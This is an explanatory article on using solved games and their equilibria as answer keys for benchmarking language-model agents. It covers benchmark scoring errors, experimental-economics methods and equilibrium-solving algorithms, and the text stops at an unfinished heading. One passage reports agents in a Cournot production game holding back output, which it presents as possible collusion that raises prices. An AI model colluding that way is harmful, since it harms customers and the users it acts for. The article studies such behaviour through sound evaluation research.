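# Using solved games as answer keys for judging AI agents

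## Games, equilibria and what an answer key consists of

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's gain depends on what the others do. Researchers now use it to test language models, the text-producing programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies have begun to deploy these models as agents that negotiate and buy on behalf of their users. The usual procedure is to place the model in a game whose solution mathematicians have already worked out, and to measure how far its play departs from that solution. A game in this role is a reference game. Its solution, together with the rule that turns play into a score, is the answer key. (Linguists use "reference game" for something else: a task in which a speaker describes an object so that a listener can pick it out.)

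### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

The basic definitions come from *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), which describes a finite game as a set of players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. The payoff stands for whatever the player wants more of, such as money or points. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player does in every situation it may face. In a game where everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy is a single action, but in poker it has to cover every hand the player could be dealt and every bet the opponent could make.

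A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff against the other players' given strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash assumed that the players do not collaborate or communicate.

Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows why an equilibrium can require players to choose at random. Two players, Even and Odd, each turn a coin to heads or tails without seeing the other's. Even wins Odd's penny if the coins match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ. Even's payoff comes first in each cell.

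| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Even: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell the loser would rather have made the other choice, so no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. The players need mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with set probabilities. Suppose Even shows heads with probability p. Odd's average payoff is then 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails. Odd does better by always playing tails if p is above 1/2, and by always playing heads if p is below 1/2, so Odd can exploit any p other than 1/2. The same calculation applies to Odd's probabilities, so the only equilibrium is for both to play 50/50. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

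A player's equilibrium probabilities therefore depend on the opponent's payoffs and not on the player's own, which most people find odd. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested language models on a version of the game built around this fact. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row's prize is k for Top and Left, 2 for Bottom and Right, and 1 otherwise. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, and the two are equal when q = 1/k. Raising k thus changes how often Column should play Left, while Row should still choose Top half the time.

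The prisoner's dilemma raises a different difficulty. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. Against a defector it earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays more than the alternative whatever the other player does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Yet it leaves each player with 1 where mutual cooperation would have given each 3. The particular numbers do not matter so long as they keep this order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the RAND mathematicians who usually get the credit for discovering the game, saw in it a counterexample to the idea that equilibria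 are the natural "solutions" of games. The doubt about using equilibrium as a standard is thus as old as the game itself. (All this concerns a single round. Repetition can change the equilibria, because players can then reward and punish one another.)

### Why evaluators want such keys

An evaluator can score an agent's play in a solved game with arithmetic alone, whereas grading its negotiation or business plan requires trusting the judgement of a person, or of a model standing in for one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early and fairly complete case for using solved games in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, which introduced GAMA-Bench, a benchmark of eight classic games. They argued that simple games capture many real situations and that the equilibrium gives a measurable standard. An evaluator can also change the parameters to produce new variants, which helps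 because a model's training data may include the textbook version. They put ten copies of one model into each game, ran the simultaneous games for twenty rounds, and converted the results to a scale from 0 to 100. The best of their thirteen models, Gemini-1.5-Pro, averaged 69.8. Those models are long out of date, but the design is still a useful example.

One of the eight games shows how a continuous scale gives more information than a pass-or-fail score. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. An average choice of 30 is closer to that solution than an average of 50, but pass-or-fail scoring would count both as wrong.

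Varying a game's parameters can reveal that an agent scored well by luck. In the El Farol game, players decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if no more than a certain share of them go. Huang and colleagues varied that share and found that GPT-3.5 went about half the time regardless, so it would have looked skilful if they had tested only a bar with room for half the players.

The later *GenStrat* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) automates the variation with a program that generates new two-player betting games on demand, so that a model cannot have memorised the solution. Its benchmark contains 50 of these games, 27 of which the researchers solved. Most of the hardest games, on which the models differed most, were too large to solve exactly on one machine, so evaluators lack an exact answer key for many of the games where it would be most useful.

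### The three pieces, and an error in each

An answer key consists of a formal model of the situation, a solution of that model, and a rule that scores play against the solution. Any one of these can be wrong even when the other two are right. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), a benchmark of small coordination problems, the model is a table of payoffs. A program finds the equilibria by searching every cell and running a standard algorithm for mixed strategies, then stores them as the solution. The scoring rule compares the agents' joint payoff with the joint payoffs from the worst symmetric equilibrium and from the best and worst outcomes in the table.

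In GenStrat, the language model reads a rulebook in English, while a game engine runs the play. Checks after the tournament found twelve rulebooks that misstated when the engine deducts a hidden cost, and others that left out details. An agent that reasoned perfectly from such a text would have been solving a slightly different game. When Shadarevian and colleagues reran matches with corrected text and a corrected engine, no model moved by more than one rank. Having both players read the same faulty rules partly protects a ranking from these errors. That protection is weaker when the opponent is an equilibrium strategy computed from the engine's rules rather than the text.

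A formal model can also be accurate and still omit something the agents respond to. Multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by the same positive number does not change its solution. Yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that cooperation changed with the scale in all five language models tested. A cooperation rate from such a game therefore depends partly on the payoff scale the experimenter chose.

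GAMA-Bench contains an error in its solution of the standard El Farol game, which has ten players. Going to the bar is worth 10 if at most six players go and 0 if more do, and staying home is worth 5. Huang and colleagues state that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies (plans that involve no chance) and that the optimal plan is to go with probability 60 percent. But the game has a pure equilibrium whenever exactly six players go. Each of the six earns 10 and would get only 5 at home, while each of the other four earns 5 and would get 0 as a seventh guest, so nobody gains by switching. The benchmark's score measures how far the share of players at the bar lies from 60 percent in each round, so this equilibrium earns a perfect score. Ten players who each follow the recommended plan independently miss the target by about 1.2 players per round on average, through chance alone.

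The benchmark's auction has a faulty scoring rule. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so a bidder should offer somewhat less than the item is worth to it. With ten bidders whose valuations are independent and uniformly distributed, the equilibrium bid is nine-tenths of the bidder's valuation. Huang and colleagues took the optimal strategy to be simply bidding below one's valuation, and based the score on the average of (v − b)/v, where v is the valuation and b the bid. This quantity grows as the bid falls and is largest at a bid of zero, which will almost never win.

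Scoring rules can also fail less visibly. Foster varied which action the prompt listed first, so that each action came first in half the prompts. In the version of his game with k = 2, which is matching pennies with different prizes, Gemma 4 played Row, reasoned step by step, and chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Its pooled share for each action was therefore exactly one half, and it would earn full marks under a rule that compares pooled shares with the equilibrium, although an opponent who knew the order of the list could beat it every time. Three newer commercial models chose the first-listed action in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. As Foster concluded, the even split came from the design of the prompts, not from any mixing by the models.

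### Four questions for one key

Even a flawless answer key only measures how far an agent's play is from equilibrium. The meaning of that distance depends on what the evaluator wanted to know. Evaluators use the same kind of key to test at least four things: whether an agent plays competently, colludes, cooperates, or behaves like people.

Equilibrium strategies work best as an answer key for competence in games like matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an equilibrium strategy limits a player's expected losses against any opponent, and losing to it is a fair sign of weakness. On GenStrat's solved games, the five most advanced models tested broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

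*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a Cournot game, in which rival firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Given prompts that covered several rounds, the agents tended to cooperate instead of settling at the Nash equilibrium. Firms cooperate in this game by holding back output, which raises the price for customers. The equilibrium represents ordinary competition, so a regulator would worry about collusion if agents earned more than it predicts.

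Suppose two agents both cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above. They fail on the competence question, because each played a dominated strategy and earned 2 points less than it would have by defecting. The same moves are a complete success on the cooperation question, because the pair earns 6 points in total, the most the table allows, whereas equilibrium play would have earned them 2.

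In published benchmarks, either action in a prisoner's dilemma can count as correct. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 490 prisoner's dilemmas as realistic stories, such as an arms race, and scores models both by whether they choose the equilibrium action and by whether they choose the action that is best for the two players' total payoff. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 98 percent on total payoff and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2 percent. Their order would have to reverse on agreement with the equilibrium, because the equilibrium action in this game never maximises the total. The contrast also depends on how the game is presented. When models saw only the payoffs, without the stories, they picked the equilibrium action about 91 percent of the time on average.

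Judging how closely an agent resembles people requires data on what people do, as well as the equilibrium. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-round experiments, so the models closest to and furthest from equilibrium both look unlike the average person. The comparison is loose because the models played ten rounds and the people played one.

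A departure from equilibrium can be evidence that an AI model behaves like people. With k = 8 in Foster's game, Row should still play Top half the time. The six models he tested with step-by-step reasoning chose it in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, and 96 percent of the human players chose it in the original laboratory experiment. Playing Top this often is a strategic error, but it simulates the human subjects almost perfectly. Economists try to account for such errors with theories of imperfect reasoning, such as quantal response and level-k.

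Evaluators do not always decide which question they are asking. GAMA-Bench includes a diner's dilemma, in which ten people split a restaurant bill equally. The costly dish is worth 20 to a diner and costs 20, while the cheap one is worth 15 and costs 10. Switching to the costly dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds only 1 to their share of the bill, so ordering it is the dominant strategy. But if everyone orders it, each diner ends up with 0, compared with 5 if everyone orders the cheap dish. Huang and colleagues introduced the game as a test of the capacity for sustained cooperation, but scored the cooperative choice, the cheap dish, as wrong. GPT-3.5, whose copies mostly ordered the cheap dish, scored 4 out of 100. Telling it to think step by step raised its score by 78.5 points and lowered the diners' combined payoff.

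## How economists have used theoretical benchmarks in experiments

Economists spent decades comparing how people played games with the games' equilibria before language models existed. The players, often students, brought their own preferences into the laboratory. A student who would rather be generous than earn two dollars more is not really playing the prisoner's dilemma on the instruction sheet, so its equilibrium doesn't show what that student should do. Experimenters can compare behaviour with a benchmark only if the numbers in the payoff table represent something the players want.

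### Paying people so that their preferences are known

Economists usually control participants' preferences with induced value theory, which Vernon Smith set out in *Experimental economics* (1976) and *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Smith argued that experimenters can give people known preferences by paying them according to what they do. In his laboratory markets, each buyer gets a card with a private value, say $3.75, and keeps the difference between that value and the price paid, so a purchase at $3.00 earns 75 cents. The commodity does not exist, but the buyer has a reason to buy it only at prices below $3.75. Sellers get cards showing their costs. From the cards, the experimenter can draw the supply and demand curves and work out the price at which the market should clear.

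The method depends on a few conditions, which Healy restates in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides. People must prefer more of the reward to less (nonsatiation). The reward must depend on their actions in a way they understand (saliency), so a fee for turning up doesn't qualify. It must also be large enough to outweigh other motives, such as boredom or the effort of thinking (dominance).

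The mathematical argument for these benchmarks relies mainly on nonsatiation, the assumption that a subject always prefers more money to less. Let M(a) be the money that action a earns, and u(M) the subject's utility from money. If u always rises with M, the action that maximises u(M(a)) also maximises M(a), so the experimenter does not need to know the form of u. The argument is weaker when payoffs depend on chance, because someone who prefers more money to less may still choose either $5 for certain or an even chance of $11. A benchmark for a game with random outcomes therefore also needs an assumption about attitudes to risk.

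Dominance is harder to check. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Smith (1980) paid his traders a 5-cent commission on top of their profits, a common way to compensate for the effort of trading. He conceded that this controls only the gross value of an outcome, since nobody can observe how burdensome a subject finds the thinking. He also recommended keeping each subject's payoffs private, so that envy and kindness affect choices less.

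A theoretical benchmark is of little use unless the experimenter knows the subjects' preferences. In a first-price auction with ten bidders, for example, the equilibrium bid is nine-tenths of the bidder's valuation. A bid of 45 is right for someone who values the item at 50 but 9 too low for someone who values it at 60. An experimenter who does not know the valuation cannot tell whether the bid is correct, because any bid is correct for some valuation.

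### What stands in for payment when the player is a language model

A language model has no use for money, so researchers write the objective into the prompt. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave each simulated bidder a valuation and told it that its top priority was to maximise expected profit. Smith wrote in 1980 that human subjects who act as if make-believe profits were real can also produce informative results, but that those results are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the group of subjects and the complexity of the task.

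Researchers differ in whether they mention payment to a model. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve published experiments on language models. Four described a hypothetical payment, two did so for only some tasks, and six did not. The paper also quotes a reply from earlier work in which a model refused to take part because it could not accept tokens as payment.

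Offers of money seem to have no effect on how well models work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Some prompts promised pay for each correct answer, but accuracy did not detectably change. This is less of a concern for tasks like these, because a model asked for a sum will presumably try to get it right anyway. But a game has no right answer apart from the objective, so it matters whether the model adopts the points as its objective.

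Consistent choices are some evidence that a model has adopted an objective, but they do not show which one, and it may differ from the payoffs in the table. Wang and colleagues had four models divide 100 points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds, at exchange rates that varied between rounds. They computed an index that equals 1 when a set of choices is compatible with maximising some utility function. When the reward came from one account chosen at random, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 1.000, compared with 0.881 to 0.980 for people in similar experiments. Giving the models personas, such as an occupation, did not change the index but significantly changed the preferences they showed in other games.

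The other conditions can also fail. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma with penalties as payoffs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku played it in Vietnamese with the penalties scaled down to a tenth, it appeared to misread the numbers and maximised its penalties, which is a failure of saliency. In GT-HarmBench, models behaved differently when they read the same games as stories instead of bare payoffs, which looks more like a failure of dominance. A prompt that shows both players' payoffs, as the usual table does, removes the privacy that Smith relied on to limit concern for others.

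### Theory as a hypothesis and theory as a yardstick

Once the values are known, an experimenter can test a theory against data that may refute it. The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown that, under certain assumptions, the price in a market with steadily growing demand always stays below the clearing price. Smith tested this in a market with 27 people, described in his 1980 chapter. In the first three trading periods, only one of fifteen contracts was above the clearing price, as Arrow's model implied. By the fifth period, only one contract was below it, and a second market with 47 people produced much the same result. Traders who had watched prices rise had come to expect further rises. Smith treated the result as evidence against the model's prediction rather than as an error by the traders.

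An experimenter can also use a theory as a yardstick, in which case the results do not test the theory. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, recalls telling another Nobel laureate about his work comparing procedures that groups can use to decide how much of a public good to provide. (Public goods, such as street lighting, benefit people whether or not they pay.) The laureate objected that an experimenter who already knows the best allocation can simply impose it. Nobody outside the laboratory knows the best allocation, but Smith knew it for his experiments and his subjects did not, so he could measure how close each procedure brought them to it.

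A theoretical benchmark shows how far and in what direction behavior departs from equilibrium, but not why. When people depart from equilibrium, economists often conclude that the theory has left something out, but when language models do, evaluators often conclude that the models reason badly. Either conclusion requires evidence beyond the departure itself.

### What a deviation refutes

Every test of an equilibrium prediction also tests the assumptions used to set up the experiment. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, and Smith discusses it under its philosophical name, the Duhem-Quine problem. A hypothesis and a set of auxiliary assumptions together imply an observation. If that observation does not occur, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone.

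One common auxiliary assumption is that the stakes were high enough. When people depart from equilibrium, a theorist can object that they earned too little to care. The experimenter can then raise the payments, but if the departure persists, the theorist can keep asking for higher pay, so no result will ever refute the theory. If the departure disappears at ten times the original pay, the experimenter has found a pay threshold that isn't part of the theory. Smith considered it a minor scandal that economists raise this objection at all, because their own models predict the same choice at any level of pay.

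When play in a game departs from the theoretical benchmark, the fault usually lies in the equilibrium concept, the assumed preferences or the assumed beliefs. Suppose that a player in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 values the other's payoff at w times its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w. If w is above 2/3, cooperating is better in both cases, so two such players who cooperate are in equilibrium. Their behaviour refutes only the assumption that they care only about their own points. If w is between 1/4 and 2/3, the player does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, so its choice depends on what it believes the other will do.

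Language models can have mistaken beliefs about their opponents. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested whether models could tell from the record of a repeated game which of two types of opponent they faced. The models managed each step of the inference separately but failed when they had to combine the steps. A model with this weakness could misidentify its opponent's type and still play a perfect best response to the type it believed it faced.

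Experimenters can rule out some of these explanations by design. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so misjudging an opponent can't explain the divider's choice. Rubinstein (1999), in *Experience from a Course in Game Theory*, gave this game to his undergraduates without paying them. He found that 52 percent took the whole sum and 35 percent shared it equally. He used the game to teach that monetary payoffs differ from game payoffs.

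Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, dealt with beliefs by telling each model the exact rule that its scripted partner would follow. They put three models through three social dilemmas, including a public goods game, and fitted this utility function to the choices, up to a constant scale:

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

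X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is an environmental outcome that the game reports but does not pay for. The model places weights m, q and e on earnings, inequality and the environment, and a is the share of the earnings weight that goes to its partner's earnings. The researchers also estimated how imperfectly the model acts on these weights, for example how far ahead it plans and how often it chooses at random.

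Abels and colleagues also estimated the same weights from fifteen sets of simple choice tasks outside the games. Those weights did not consistently predict how the models played the dilemmas, whereas a description fitted to one dilemma kept some predictive value in the others. An evaluator therefore cannot safely measure a model's preferences in a separate test and carry them over to a game. Fitting everything jointly does not remove the ambiguity either. A low contribution to the public good can reflect little concern for the partner or short-sighted planning, and the data may fit both accounts. (Economists' long dispute over why people overbid in first-price auctions has the same source, since risk aversion and misjudged chances of winning can imply identical bids.)

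### The traveler's dilemma

Another way to learn what drives behaviour is to change a game's payoffs and see how people's choices change. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) did this with ten games, some simultaneous and some sequential, which subjects played only once. Behaviour matched the equilibrium well in one version of each game, the "treasure", but not in another version with different payoffs.

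Their best-known example is the traveler's dilemma. An airline loses two travelers' identical luggage and asks each to claim between 180 and 300 cents. It pays both travelers the lower of the two claims, then transfers R cents from the higher claimant to the lower one, unless the claims are equal.

Suppose both travellers claim 300. Either could claim 299 and receive 299 + R, which is more than 300 as long as R exceeds 1. The same is true of every other shared claim above 180: either traveller would gain by claiming one less. Unequal claims are not an equilibrium either, because the higher claimant could avoid the penalty by matching the lower claim. At 180, neither traveller can go lower, and going higher costs R. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to claim 180, whether R is 5 or 180.

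When the penalty R was 180, about 80 percent of Goeree and Holt's subjects claimed 180. When R was 5, about the same share claimed 300. The equilibrium was the same in both cases, but lowering the penalty moved most people's claims from the bottom of the range to the top.

Expected payoffs make their behaviour look sensible. Suppose a traveller expects the other to claim 300 with probability p and 180 otherwise. With R = 5, claiming 300 earns 300p + 175(1 − p) on average, and claiming 180 earns 185p + 180(1 − p), so the high claim is better whenever p is above 1/24. With R = 180, the high claim earns 300p and the low claim earns 360p + 180(1 − p), so the low claim is better whatever p is.

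With an answer key containing only the equilibrium, a claim of 180 would get full marks in both versions. But if 80 percent of opponents claimed 300 when R = 5 and the rest claimed 180, claiming 180 would earn a player 184 cents on average, while claiming 300 would earn 275.

Some theorists have looked for solutions that change with the penalty, R. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) evaluates an outcome by the least a player could receive if the other player deviated from it for their own gain. When both claim 300 and R is 5, the opponent gains only by claiming 296 to 299, which leaves the player with at least 291. When R is 180, the opponent gains even by dropping to 180, which leaves the player with nothing. The solution is therefore the highest pair of claims when the penalty is small and the Nash equilibrium when it is large. People's claims also fall as the penalty rises.

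Goeree and Holt found a similar contrast in matching pennies, in the experiment whose structure Foster later used with language models. With symmetric payoffs, 48 percent of row players chose Top, almost exactly the 50 percent that equilibrium requires. That result alone might suggest that people mix as the theory prescribes. But when the payoffs were changed in ways that left the equilibrium at 50 percent, the share choosing Top rose to 96 percent when the row player's prize for Top and Left was eight times the smallest prize, and fell to 8 percent when it was barely above the smallest prize.

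Rubinstein's students also came close to the theoretical benchmark in one role of a zero-sum game, but not in the other. The row player should choose Top a third of the time, and 37 percent of the students did. He then asked them to play as the column player, who should choose Right two-thirds of the time, and 86 percent chose it.

A single match with theory is weak evidence that an agent reasons as the theory assumes. The agent may be following a cruder rule, such as choosing each option equally often when the payoffs look symmetric, that gives the same answer at those payoffs. Evaluators need to vary the payoffs until the cruder rule and the theory give different answers.

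### Testing the direction of change

A comparative static is a prediction about how behaviour changes when a parameter changes. In matching pennies, theory predicted that a larger prize for the row players would not change their choices, but it did. The share of column players choosing Left fell from 48 to 16 percent, compared with a predicted fall from 50 to 12.5 percent. Comparative statics can be correct even when the predicted levels are wrong. If all bidders bid a tenth too high for some reason outside the theory, its comparison of two auctions may still be correct.

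Shah and colleagues used this idea to study whether language models can stand in for people in auction experiments. People bid closer to theory in some formats than in others. In a first-price auction, bidders must work out how far below their valuation to bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only the second-highest bid, so bidding one's exact valuation is a dominant strategy. Bidders in an ascending clock auction have the same incentive, but the price rises step by step and they only have to decide whether to stay in, which people find easier.

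The researchers tested five models in seven auction formats, with three bidders in each auction, all using the same model. They measured the average distance between the actual and the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. Published experiments rarely include individual bids, so the researchers reconstructed the human figures by fitting a statistical model of bidding to the published summaries. The table shows the five formats in which each bidder knows what the item is worth to them. A dash means fewer than 30 usable bids, and "related values" means that the bidders' valuations share a common component.

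| Average deviation from theory (%) | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 38.2 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 53.1 | 1.4 |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | – | – | – |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 54.9 | 0.2 |
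| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | – | 5.7 | – | – |

GPT-4o ranked eight of the ten pairs of formats in the same order as people and two in the opposite order. Its Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was therefore (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored 0.67 on the four formats with enough bids.

The sizes and directions of the errors matched much less well. No model fell within the uncertainty band for people in more than two of the five formats. In second-price auctions with independent values, people bid above their valuation 67 percent of the time and below it 6 percent of the time, whereas 81 percent of GPT-4o's departures from theory were bids that were too low. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that in two games, one of which was rock-paper-scissors, models depart from equilibrium in the same ways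 as people but to a greater degree. The auction results show that this does not hold generally, since GPT-4o strayed less than people in both clock formats.

The models also reproduced some effects of changing the rules or their description. Describing a second-price auction in terms of a clock makes people bid more truthfully, and it did the same for GPT-4o and Claude, though not for Gemini, which was already close to truthful. In a simulated online marketplace, 63 percent of decisive bids came in the last period when the auction had a fixed end, but only 7 percent did when late bids extended it. People also bid late more often on eBay, where auctions had a fixed end, than on early Amazon, where late bids extended them.

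Five formats are few for a ranking, and the human order is partly uncertain. The figures for the closed clock and the independent-values second-price auction are 5.8 and 5.6, with widely overlapping uncertainty bands. This pair accounts for one of GPT-4o's two disagreements. The human experiments behind the independent-values figures also used five or ten bidders, not three.

The choice of model matters even more. The small Llama model completely reversed the human ranking. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it bids, was so close to equilibrium that its few errors gave no useful information about which formats people find hard. If newer reasoning models bid the same way, they will represent people less well than older models do, even though they bid better. Shah and colleagues recommend using models to screen for which of two auction designs people will find harder, after checking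 the models against human data. They advise against using them to forecast how far or in which direction people will err.

### Rubinstein's doubts

Rubinstein, a game theorist, questions whether equilibrium should guide predictions or advice. He regards game theory as the study of considerations that people use, or might use, in strategic situations, and he does not think its models describe how people actually play. He also writes that he has never understood how an equilibrium analysis can support a recommendation for a real game.

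He found plenty of examples in the 41 experiments he ran in his course. In one, students tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess and could not pick 0. The only equilibrium outcome is for everyone to pick 1, but the winning number was 18, so a student who followed the equilibrium would have lost. Another was a centipede game, in which two players took turns either stopping the game or letting it continue, for up to 100 periods. The equilibrium is to stop immediately, but only about 10 percent of the students did so, and 49 percent chose never to stop.

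Rubinstein also argued that his unpaid experiments gave much the same results as stricter ones, which would make Smith's payments less important. His figures only partly support this. In his ultimatum game, one player proposed how to divide 100 shekels, and the other could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. About 35 percent of his students offered a single shekel, whereas almost nobody in earlier experiments, paid or unpaid, had tried to keep nearly everything. He attributed the difference to the prevailing mood in Israel, an explanation that fits Smith's warning that results from make-believe profits depend on who the subjects are.

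People's failure to play equilibrium matters little to an evaluator who uses it only as a benchmark. Rubinstein's doubt about advice is more serious, because scoring an agent's competence by its distance from equilibrium implies that it should have played the equilibrium. The strongest reply is that in two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. Even in those games, another strategy can do much better. Rubinstein asked his students to hide a treasure in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, from a seeker who could open only one. In equilibrium, both players choose each box with equal probability, so the seeker finds the treasure a quarter of the time. But 54 percent of the students chose the third box, so a seeker who knew this could have found the treasure more than half the time.

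## Finding the solution by formula, exact computation or simulation

An equilibrium strategy protects a player in a zero-sum game only if the evaluator has identified it correctly. For some games, a person can derive a formula for the solution by hand. A computer can solve others exactly if they are small enough. For larger games, researchers let programs play one another until their strategies come close to an equilibrium. A formula is exact only for the idealised game it describes. Simulation can handle larger and more complicated games, but it may stop at strategies that are not close to an equilibrium.

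### Deriving a bid

Take a first-price auction with two bidders. Each knows their own value for the item, v, and that the other's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Assume that both follow the same rule β, which turns a value into a bid, and that bids rise with values. The rule is an equilibrium if it is a best response to itself.

Consider a bidder with value v who bids as if the value were z, and so bids β(z). Because bids rise with values, this bid wins when the other bidder's value is below z. Values are uniform, so that happens with probability z, and they are independent, so the probability does not depend on v. (Ties have probability zero because values can be any number in the range.) A risk-neutral bidder cares only about the average profit:

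z(v − β(z))

In equilibrium this must be largest at z = v, where the bidder simply follows the rule. Setting the derivative to zero at that point gives

v − β(v) − vβ′(v) = 0

The last two terms add up to minus the derivative of vβ(v), so that derivative equals v. This means vβ(v) is v²/2 plus a constant, and setting v = 0 shows that the constant is zero. The equilibrium bid is β(v) = v/2. Under this rule the average profit is vz − z²/2, which does peak at z = v. With n bidders, the same method gives β(v) = (n − 1)v/n.

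Each assumption affects the answer. If both bidders were risk-averse and valued a profit of x at √x, the equilibrium bid would be 2v/3. An agent that bids 0.60 for an item it values at 0.90 has bid 0.15 too much under the risk-neutral key but the right amount under the risk-averse one.

### Linear programming for zero-sum games

Suppose Even wins three pennies instead of one when both coins in matching pennies show heads. If Even shows heads with probability p, its average winnings are 4p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. Even wants the highest floor u that it can guarantee:

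maximise u, subject to 4p − 1 ≥ u and 1 − 2p ≥ u

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a quantity under constraints that are linear in the unknowns. The solution is p = 1/3, which guarantees Even a third of a penny per round. Odd solves the mirror-image problem, finding the lowest cap on Even's winnings, and can hold Even to a third of a penny per round by showing heads a third of the time.

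Even can guarantee 1/3 and Odd can hold Even to 1/3, so neither can guarantee a better result. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) explains that no floor, the payoff a player can guarantee, can exceed any cap, the payoff the opponent can hold that player to. If a floor and a cap are equal, both must therefore be optimal. By the minimax theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a pair. Anyone can check a solution by computing its floor and cap and confirming that they match, without trusting the software that produced it.

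### Lemke–Howson for other two-player games

When both players can gain at once, one player's floor is no longer the other's cap. The solver has to work with a different condition, which von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, takes as the starting point: in an equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best response. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, from 1964, lets one action break this condition and then adjusts the strategies until it holds again. Here is von Stengel's example, with Row's payoff first:

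| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Middle | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| Bottom | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

Suppose Middle is the exception and Row starts by playing it. Column's best response is Right. Against Right, Row does best with Bottom, so the algorithm moves Row's probability from Middle to Bottom until Left is as good for Column as Right, which happens when Row plays Middle with probability 3/5 and Bottom with probability 2/5. It then moves Column's probability from Right to Left until Middle is a best response again, which happens when Column plays Left with probability 1/3. Every action in use is now a best response, so the algorithm stops.

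If Top had been the exception, the algorithm would have stopped immediately at Top and Left, which is also an equilibrium. The game has a third equilibrium, in which Row plays Top two-thirds of the time and Middle otherwise, and Column plays Left two-thirds of the time. From the usual starting point, the algorithm can't reach this equilibrium with any of the five possible exceptions. It can reach it by restarting from an equilibrium already found, but von Stengel cites a three-by-three game in which even restarts miss two of the three equilibria.

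*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* uses Lemke–Howson to find equilibria and measures agents against the worst symmetric one, but the worst one the solver finds may not be the worst that exists. An evaluator can find all the equilibria by trying every combination of actions the players might use, but for two players with n actions each, the number of combinations grows roughly as 4^n.

Lemke–Howson can also take exponential time on some games, according to *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023). Exact payoff ties can stall it, so *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* adds small random amounts to the payoffs of its three-action games while solving them, then reports the solution against the original payoffs. With three or more players, expected payoffs involve products of several players' probabilities, and solving the game becomes much harder.

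### The sequence form for hidden information

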